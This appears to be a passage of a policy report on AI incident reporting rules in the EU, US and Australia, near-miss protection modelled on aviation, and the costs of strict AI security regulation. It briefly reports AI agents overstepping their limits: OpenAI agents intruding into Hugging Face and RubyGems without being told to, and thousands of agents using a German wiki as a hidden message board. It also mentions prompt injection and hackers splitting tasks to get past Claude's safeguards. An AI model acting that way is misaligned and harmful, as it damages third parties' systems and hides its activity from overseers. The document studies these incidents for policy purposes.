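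Both duties cover an attack on an AI system only if it causes death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider would have to report a prompt injection that led a grid operator's assistant to cause lasting damage to the network, but not one that an engineer spotted in time, although the warning would be just as useful to other operators.

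The Act never mentions near misses. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, mentions them three times, according to Hennis. Signatories must consider their own near misses when they identify risks, update their reports on a model or reassess their safety framework, but they don't have to tell anyone else about them.

### What OpenAI reported

The incidents of 2026 show how much the reporting threshold matters. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but not the RubyGems attack, and infers that the company may read the duty to report narrowly. OpenAI said publicly that it could not confirm its agents had tried to exploit security flaws at RubyGems.

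Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki that its agents used as a message board. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took questions about the wiki and confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Hennis took this to be a report about the wiki and argued that OpenAI had gone further than the law demanded. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, which is probably right. In the remarks that ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quotes, Regnier does not say which incident the report concerned, and it may well have been the Hugging Face attack.

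Regnier also declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. Nor can other developers learn from this case how much delay the AI Office will accept.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the Hugging Face attack was reportable but future incidents may not be. The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and a developer might claim this exemption for an internal model it never intends to sell. The AI Office may soon answer the question, because it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

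### Incidents with many agents and many recipients

The researchers who investigated the wiki attributed the edits to 3,103 agents. Almost no single edit would look serious on its own.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident through one event. They cite an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked hackers gave Claude their work in small tasks that each looked innocent. They argue that the draft does not make clear whether such an attack would be reportable.

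Separate draft guidelines partly fill this gap. Several linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system for classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). That would help with a team of agents that a utility runs to balance its grid. It would help much less when agents from two unrelated companies interact, since neither company may see the whole incident.

Whoever receives the reports needs to see enough of them to notice a pattern. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office will receive the serious-incident reports about those systems. The exceptions include AI in critical infrastructure, AI in many regulated products, and some AI that financial institutions provide. Reports about critical systems will therefore mostly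 go to national authorities, while reports about the models inside them go to the AI Office. If someone attacked grid assistants in three countries through the same weakness in a model, up to four authorities could each hold part of the evidence.

### The American rule for critical infrastructure

The United States has a broader reporting law that is not yet in effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 and left the details to CISA. The agency published a draft rule in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

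The draft CIRCIA rule would give organisations 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, health care and finance, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). CISA could issue subpoenas, and the government could take organisations to court if they stayed silent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

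CISA would use the reports to find trends across sectors and warn other defenders, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It would need enough analysts to do so, and it has lost a third of its staff. If a tenth of the covered organisations each reported once a year, CISA would receive about 600 reports a week.

The draft defines an incident by its effect on the computer system, whatever the method, which suits AI attacks fairly well. A prompt injection that exposed a hospital's patient records could qualify. So could an intrusion that an AI agent carried out without being told to, because the definition depends on whether someone had lawful authority, not on whether they meant harm. But the incident must be substantial and must "actually" jeopardise a system or its information, which excludes near misses. The duty to report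 falls on the organisation that suffers the incident, so a developer whose agent broke into a hospital might not have to report it, even if the hospital had not noticed the intrusion.

| | AI Act, powerful models | AI Act, high-risk systems | CIRCIA, draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in early December 2026 | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Time to report | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days | 72 hours |
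| Attack on an AI system | If it causes a listed harm | If it causes a listed harm | If it substantially affects a system or its data |
| Near miss | No | No | No |
| Several agents | Not addressed | Draft guidance assumes one system | Not addressed |

### When a firm says it found the breach

The reporting deadline under CIRCIA starts when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which comes before it has proof, and only the organisation knows when it formed that belief.

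Lin and She found evidence that some firms misstate when they discovered a breach. They studied 250 serious cybersecurity incidents that American firms disclosed between 2010 and 2021. State breach notification laws set time limits for disclosure, and firms usually tell the authorities when a breach began, when they discovered it and when it ended. Outsiders cannot observe the true discovery date, so Lin and She checked whether the firm's insiders were selling its shares from 45 trading days before the stated discovery date to 45 trading days after it.

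Insider sales rose sharply in the ten days before the stated discovery date and then returned to normal. In 24% of the incidents, insiders sold more than usual in that period, with an average volume of about $1 million. Lin and She also matched each firm with a similar one in the same industry that had never had an incident, and found that sales outside the insiders' normal routine were significantly higher at the breached firms. By selling early, the insiders avoided a loss of 4.8% over the next 180 days. The simplest explanation is that some managers knew about the breach before their firm said it had discovered it.

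The true share of firms that lied could be higher or lower than 24%. Some insiders will have sold for unrelated reasons, and a manager who knew about a breach but did not trade would not appear in the data. A firm may also have received an alarming alert before it confirmed the breach, and honestly reported the date of confirmation. Still, the pattern fits deliberate delay. It was stronger for severe breaches and for firms that faced a disclosure deadline. Suspicious firms tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail, as if they had used the extra days to fix the problem. Strong internal controls and a high risk of lawsuits made misreporting less likely.

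A false discovery date matters for any study that uses dwell time to compare regimes. Suppose an intruder enters on 1 March, staff find the breach on 11 March, and the firm discloses it on 20 April. The law allows 30 days from discovery, so the firm is ten days late. To hide the delay, it says it found the breach on 25 March.

| | True | As reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | 10 days | 24 days |
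| Time from discovery to disclosure | 40 days | 26 days |

A firm that reports a falsely late detection date looks slow at detection but punctual at reporting. Firms in a country without a deadline have less reason to falsify the date, so a comparison of reported dwell times would make the strict regime look worse at detection than it is. A researcher who compared the same country before and after a new deadline could conclude that detection had worsened when only the reported dates had changed.

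How much this error matters depends on how long intrusions last. If a quarter of firms moved the date by ten days, the average dwell time would rise by two and a half days. This would hardly matter for ordinary 200-day breaches, but it would double the figure for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which lasted at most two and a half days. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring three timestamps from the organisation's logs instead of one stated date: when software first raised an alert, when a person read it, and when staff concluded that it was an attack.

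### Protected reports in aviation

Aviation took a different approach after a crash that a warning about an earlier near miss could have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

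The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. If the FAA finds out about a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives several thousand a month.

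Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. Denmark's parliament then made the reports confidential and protected controllers who filed them within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents or gross negligence. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to about 980 in the year after.

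That is a 65-fold increase, but it exaggerates the effect because many of the new reports concerned minor events that controllers had rarely reported before. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. This threefold rise is a better measure of how many serious events had gone unreported, because Danish airspace is very unlikely to have become three times as dangerous within a year.

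Denmark's reporting system was mandatory from the start, although supporters of voluntary reporting sometimes cite it. The reform that promised controllers protection also allowed authorities to punish them for failing to report an incident. The results therefore reflect both the duty to report and the promise of protection, and cannot show which did more.

### How well the comparison with aviation holds

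Most of the pilots and controllers who send these reports mainly fear losing their licence or job, and a regulator can remove that fear with a simple promise. An AI company has to worry about customers, shareholders and courts in several countries, and no single agency can protect it from all of them. Its lawyers might advise it not to report even if the regulator promised never to fine it.

The closest equivalent to a pilot is an engineer who sees an agent do something alarming. The engineer may mainly fear the employer's reaction, so protecting only the company would not help. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the EU's draft guidelines for offering no clear route for reports from whistleblowers, users or researchers. In 2026 outside researchers uncovered two of the most important OpenAI cases, so a system that accepts reports only from companies would leave out some of the best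 sources.

More reports also do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but engines, navigation equipment and training have improved too, and nobody knows how much of the gain came from confidential reports. The Danish figures show that people reported more of what they saw, but not that controllers noticed more or that pilots had fewer near collisions afterwards.

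AI companies could also file far more reports than aviation analysts have to handle. An aviation analyst can read a thousand reports in a year, but AI companies were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026 alone, and they would have a strong reason to file all of them if a report brought protection. The important reports could then be lost among the rest, as with the banks in Takáts's model. The FAA limits such abuse by not waiving penalties for pilots it found in violation within the previous five years. An AI rule could similarly withdraw protection from a developer that keeps reporting the same fault without repairing it.

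### Combining a duty with protection

Legislators could combine the two models by requiring prompt reports of serious harm, with penalties for failing to report, and protecting organisations that report near misses. OpenAI's early warnings of May and June 2026 would have fallen under the near-miss protection.

The Australian government plans to make incident notification mandatory and has accepted its review's recommendation to explore protection for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee separately proposed extending the country's "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that provided it. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of the new law did not mention these protections. Because they cover voluntary disclosures, a company might also lose them once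 the law made its report compulsory.

Europe's Code of Practice offers companies less protection than CIRCIA. It states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which removes one reason for silence, but the AI Office can still fine a company over the incident it reported. CIRCIA bars regulators from taking enforcement action against an organisation solely on the basis of what it told CISA, and litigants cannot use the report as evidence. Both of CIRCIA's protections cover only the report, not the facts behind it, so a patient could still sue a hospital over stolen records but would have to prove the case from other evidence. AI rules could adopt the same distinction, so that companies could report near misses without escaping responsibility for harm.

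Companies also need protection that lasts. A 2015 American law shields them from liability when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government. It expired on 1 October 2025, and on 12 November Congress renewed it only until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. A company will put little trust in an 11-week extension when the information it shares might lead to a lawsuit years later.

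The rules would need to distinguish serious harm from near misses carefully, because companies would prefer to report bad events as near misses, which are protected. It would help if companies used the same form for both and the agency decided afterwards which category applied. A company that had reported honestly and on time could keep its protection against fines for late reporting even if the agency decided that the harm was serious.

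Who receives the reports may matter as much as how the law is worded. American pilots began to trust the system once their reports went to NASA, which could not punish them. The AI Office both receives reports and imposes fines. Australia plans to separate its new regulator from its AI Safety Institute, which will provide technical expertise. Near-miss reports could therefore go to the institute, with enforcement left to the regulator.

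## What strict rules cost in time and new products, and when delay weakens defence

Duties to monitor, test, audit and report take money and staff time, and some also delay new products. A hospital under a strict regime might pay for audits and extra logs, receive an AI system for reading X-rays a year late, and never get a scheduling assistant because a small company chose not to develop it. If the late product is a tool for sorting security alerts, attackers also gain time. Economists have measured compliance costs, delays and missing products in several industries. No study seems to have measured them for AI security rules, or estimated how many attacks go unnoticed because a defensive tool arrived late.

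### The cost of crossing a threshold

French labour law becomes much more demanding once a firm has 50 employees. It must then create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to study how such rules affect innovation. Firms just below it were unusually unlikely to innovate. They also responded less than other firms when demand grew in their export markets, apparently because growth would have taken them over the threshold.

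Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduce innovation in the whole economy by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The dip below the threshold is visible in the data, but the 5.7% depends on their economic model. Firms produced fewer incremental patents but as many radical ones, which the researchers identified by later citations or by how new the patent's text was.

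The 5.7% figure is not a forecast for AI, because it comes from labour rules and a security duty may offset part of its cost by stopping attacks. The finding about thresholds applies better to AI. For instance, a European payment firm that handles slightly less than €150 billion a year has a reason not to grow past that level, where it must by default undergo threat-led tests. A rule that added duties gradually as firms grow would weaken that incentive.

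### Waiting for approval

The best evidence on delay comes from medical devices, because regulators record when they receive and approve each application. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the US approval process than the devices that followed it. The trade news site Fierce Biotech reported that Stern put the cost of the extra wait at about $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market.

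Small firms seem to avoid going first. The Smith School of Business reports that financially constrained firms were between 25% and 52% less common among pioneers than among followers. Delay may not explain the whole gap, because these firms may have other reasons to hold back, such as the cost of research.

Stern found that approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the regulator had published objective guidelines. If the same holds for AI, a regulator could shorten the wait without lowering its requirements by stating in advance which tests it requires. The EU has yet to do this for high-risk AI because its technical standards are late.

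Looser rules can also bring more products. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of medical device that the US regulator had deregulated with types that it had not. Deregulation increased the number and quality of new devices, particularly those from small and inexperienced firms. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, deregulation can also improve safety, and the benefits lost by not deregulating about 2,500 other device types could reach $55 billion a year. That estimate generously assumes that the other types would respond in the same way, though regulators presumably began with the devices they considered safest to deregulate.

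*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that the median time from application to certificate for medical devices in the European Union is 19 to 22 months. From February 2027, each phase of the assessment will have a time limit. The paper reviewed 93 documents and found the evidence weakest on the resulting effects in health systems. Researchers can therefore estimate fairly well how long a device waits, but not how many patients are harmed by the delay.

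### Apps that disappeared and apps that nobody built

Researchers can't count products that were never built, so they have to infer the loss by comparing the number of new products before and after a law. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) did this in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the EU's privacy law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%. Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to the law.

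A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes this. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had always removed old apps, and it lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law. Janßen and colleagues note that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so this pattern fits either explanation.

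The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it also happened on Apple's store, where Google's clear-out had no effect. But the law affected developers worldwide, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that discouraged them in 2018, such as a crowded market, would look the same in the data. A survey of 650 German app developers gives some direct support. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

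The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use, so users probably missed few of them. The new apps that were never released may have been a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that the law kept out good apps as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, but this figure comes from a model in which the privacy law causes the whole decline.

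An AI security rule would affect fewer developers than a general privacy law. But if it discouraged start-ups that make defensive tools, hospitals and utilities would have fewer products to choose from, and no one could identify the products that were never developed.

### Supervised trials in British finance

Close supervision can also help new firms. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced a "regulatory sandbox", in which young financial companies test a product on a limited number of customers under restricted authorisation. A case officer helps each company design the trial and understand the rules. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found that in the two years after entering the sandbox, companies raised about 15% more capital (roughly $700,000) than companies that entered later. Sandbox companies were also more likely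 to survive than comparable firms and took out substantially more patents.

The authority admitted the companies in rounds, so later entrants can serve as a comparison group for earlier ones. An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), also matched entrants with similar companies that never took part and got almost the same result. Small and young companies gained most. Companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that help with the rules was part of the benefit.

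The authority chose which companies to admit, so the results describe promising firms with a good fit. The study measured funding, and Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to measure effects on consumers or financial stability. It therefore shows that supervision need not deter investors, but it doesn't show that supervised products were safer.

EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to set up their own AI sandboxes, according to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators can learn from the AI Act. An authority could use a sandbox to measure detection by staging attacks on an AI assistant during its trial, when few patients or customers depend on the product, and recording how many of the attacks the operator noticed.

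### AI products that came late to Europe

The most systematic evidence on AI itself is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The longest delay for a model that led the field at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU, although developers there could build on the model from the first day.

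GovAI measured the delays but had to infer the reasons from public sources. It tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. The 68 appear to include both EU and UK cases, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and nobody could yet enforce them.

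The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the EU's longer list of delays to tougher enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. The second reason matches Stern's finding on guidelines. Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the UK or the EU.

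AI assistants have been delayed in the EU more than the models behind them. In October 2026, Apple's Siri AI, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots had launched in the United States but were mostly unavailable in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). Fakti's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses* reports that Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones and iPads around the start of December, and that Apple had given no release date. Heute's *Apple-KI* cites a Bloomberg journalist who considers late March 2027 the best case.

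Apple and the European Commission disagree about why Siri AI is delayed in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that obliges the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple argues that it would have to let other companies' assistants reach users' data without essential protections. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), a Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law prevents the launch, that the decision was "Apple's only", and that the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption. The think tank CEPA noted that, in an earlier round of delays, many European policymakers suspected companies of holding products back to make a political point.

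Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU and did not exclude British iPhones, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Data protection law and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, so neither easily explains why Apple treats the two differently in the EU. The DMA's access rules are probably the main obstacle, whether they make a safe launch impossible or only unattractive. This delay should therefore not be attributed to AI security rules.

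Delaying a product also has some security benefits. Europeans avoid some attacks during the delay because nobody can hijack an assistant they have not installed, and they may benefit when American users discover faults first.

### Defensive tools that arrive late

Delaying a product that defenders need directly lowers detection, while attackers don't have to wait for approval. Suppose a hospital suffers ten attacks a year and detects 40% of them, and a new AI tool would raise that to 60%. If approval takes six months, the hospital faces five attacks without the tool and misses one that it would have caught.

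Safeguards can have a similar effect without any law, as when commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the OpenAI agents' intrusion.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability, and tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use it to secure their software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and gave access to more than 40 critical infrastructure organisations. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

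The selected defenders therefore had about two months to themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If other developers were likely to catch up in about seven months, a six-month approval process for defenders would have used up nearly all of that lead. No regulator had to approve this release, which is the case's best argument for light-touch rules.

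But the arrangement depended entirely on Anthropic, which decided who counted as a defender. A small hospital or a rural water utility was unlikely to be among the 40. A developer facing closer competition might have given defenders no head start. Repairing flaws prevents some attacks, but there are no public figures on whether the programme's participants detected more of those that still got through.

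GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and the restricted version of Mythos, at least temporarily. It suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. Such controls can keep a model from attackers, but they also take it away from defenders. A strict regime could reduce this harm by letting vetted defenders use a model while it is still under review for general release.

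### Staff who use AI without approval

Slow approval can also push staff towards tools that their employer does not monitor. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Managers at 26 of them said that staff used AI without approval, and some estimated that 80% or 90% of staff did so. Most of this use was drafting, summarising and research with public chatbots. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions, and at one organisation data-leak monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

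Some managers blamed unapproved AI use on the slow pace of regulated industries, where an organisation may plan its budget four or five years ahead and cannot easily buy a new tool. They also gave reasons unrelated to regulation: public chatbots are cheap and already on people's phones, approved tools cost money, and vendors switch on AI features in existing software without asking. The study has no comparison group of lightly regulated companies, whose staff may well use unapproved tools too. It shows that unapproved use is common under strict rules, but the claim that strict rules increase it rests on the managers' opinions.

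The only organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked public AI tools early. The block may have worked, or staff may have switched to their own phones, where their employer couldn't see it. Managers at other organisations feared that blocking would push staff to their phones, and many preferred to monitor which tools staff used and talk to them about it. Several organisations offered an approved tool before restricting public ones, which reduced unapproved use but did not end it.

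To calculate when a stricter policy backfires, suppose that attacks on staff's AI tools are spread evenly across all use, and that the employer can detect them only on tools it monitors.

| | Use on monitored tools | Attacks noticed there | Attacks noticed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval, basic checks | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Slow approval, thorough checks | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The thorough checks improve detection by half on the tools they cover, but the employer notices fewer attacks in total. To notice as many as before, the employer would need to keep at least 60% of use on monitored tools. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

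The danger is mostly potential so far. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of privacy breaches but no major incident, and no manager reported that staff were secretly running AI agents. Prompt injection can make a chatbot give a misleading summary, but it can do much more damage through an agent with access to other systems. Some users of unapproved tools were administrators with wide access, so the risk would grow quickly if they moved from chatbots to agents.

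### A break-even calculation

A strict rule is worthwhile if the benefit of the extra detection outweighs the spending and delay. In this example, again with invented figures, a company suffers four attacks a year and saves $5 million for each extra attack it detects. A strict rule would raise its detection rate by ten percentage points.

net gain from the strict rule = (attacks × extra detection × saving per detection) − (compliance + months of delay × monthly loss)

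Under the strict rule, the company would detect 0.4 more attacks a year, saving $2 million. Compliance would cost $0.8 million, and a six-month delay to a defensive tool would cost $1.8 million, at $0.3 million a month. The total cost is $2.6 million, so the light-touch rule is better by $0.6 million. If each extra detection saved $20 million instead of $5 million, the gain would be $8 million and the strict rule would be better by $5.4 million.

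The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the two rules to come out equal.

| Input | Example | Break-even | What anyone can know about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 4 | 5.2 | Only the attacks that somebody noticed |
| Extra detection | 10 points | 13 points | No measurement for AI attacks |
| Saving per extra detection | $5 million | $6.5 million | Rough estimates from past incidents |
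| Compliance cost | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | The company's own accounts |
| Length of delay | 6 months | 4 months | Visible afterwards |
| Monthly loss from delay | $0.3 million | $0.2 million | Depends on attacks the tool would have caught |

A company can look up its compliance costs and the length of the delay, but it mostly has to guess the benefits, and small errors in those guesses reverse the answer. It also can't learn much from experience, because 0.4 extra detections a year means one more attack noticed every two and a half years. Strict rules could even reduce detections if new logging duties overload the analysts. If the ten points are measured while the tool is still missing, they already include the harm from the delay, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

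The result also depends on whether the delay recurs. If it happens only once, the strict rule yields a gain of $2 million in the second year against $0.8 million in compliance costs, and is $0.6 million ahead after two years. If the company replaces its tool every year and each replacement waits six months, the loss recurs every year. Repeated delays are the more realistic assumption because AI products change so quickly.

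Legislators can control the length of the review more easily than any other input. With a 60-day limit like the one in the American AI Security Act, the delay in the example would cost $0.6 million instead of $1.8 million, and the strict rule would come out $0.6 million ahead even in the first year. Much of the argument over requiring approval is therefore about how fast the approving agency can work.

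### Losses that fall on others

The $5 million in the example covers only the company's own losses. When a grid operator fails to notice an attack, households and businesses also lose power. When OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing, Hugging Face and RubyGems had to deal with the intrusions. If each missed attack costs outsiders another $15 million, the full saving per detection is $20 million, and the strict rule is worth $5.4 million a year to society. The company still sees a loss of $0.6 million, so it will sensibly reject the extra security if the choice is voluntary.

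Even a well-run company that knows every figure in the table would spend too little on monitoring, because it pays for the monitoring and others receive most of the benefit. This is a stronger argument for making monitoring compulsory than the claim that companies are careless or ignorant.

Delay also harms outsiders. Patients wait longer for a device, and a late defensive tool leaves both a hospital and its patients exposed. If the delayed tool would have protected outsiders in the same proportion, the monthly loss rises fourfold to $1.2 million. Six months of delay then cost $7.2 million, and compliance brings the total to $8 million, which equals the value of the extra detection. Counting losses to others therefore favours the strict rule only if the rule protects outsiders better than the delayed tool would have. A regulator that counts the damage from missed attacks but not from late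 tools will be too strict, for much the same reason that the company is too lax.

Legislators could instead make companies pay for the harm that others suffer from attacks the companies miss. A company would then count the $15 million among its own costs and could choose the cheapest way to avoid it. But a hospital may be unable to pay for the damage. Victims can also sue only over attacks that somebody discovers, so liability without a duty to monitor would again reward companies for not looking for attacks.
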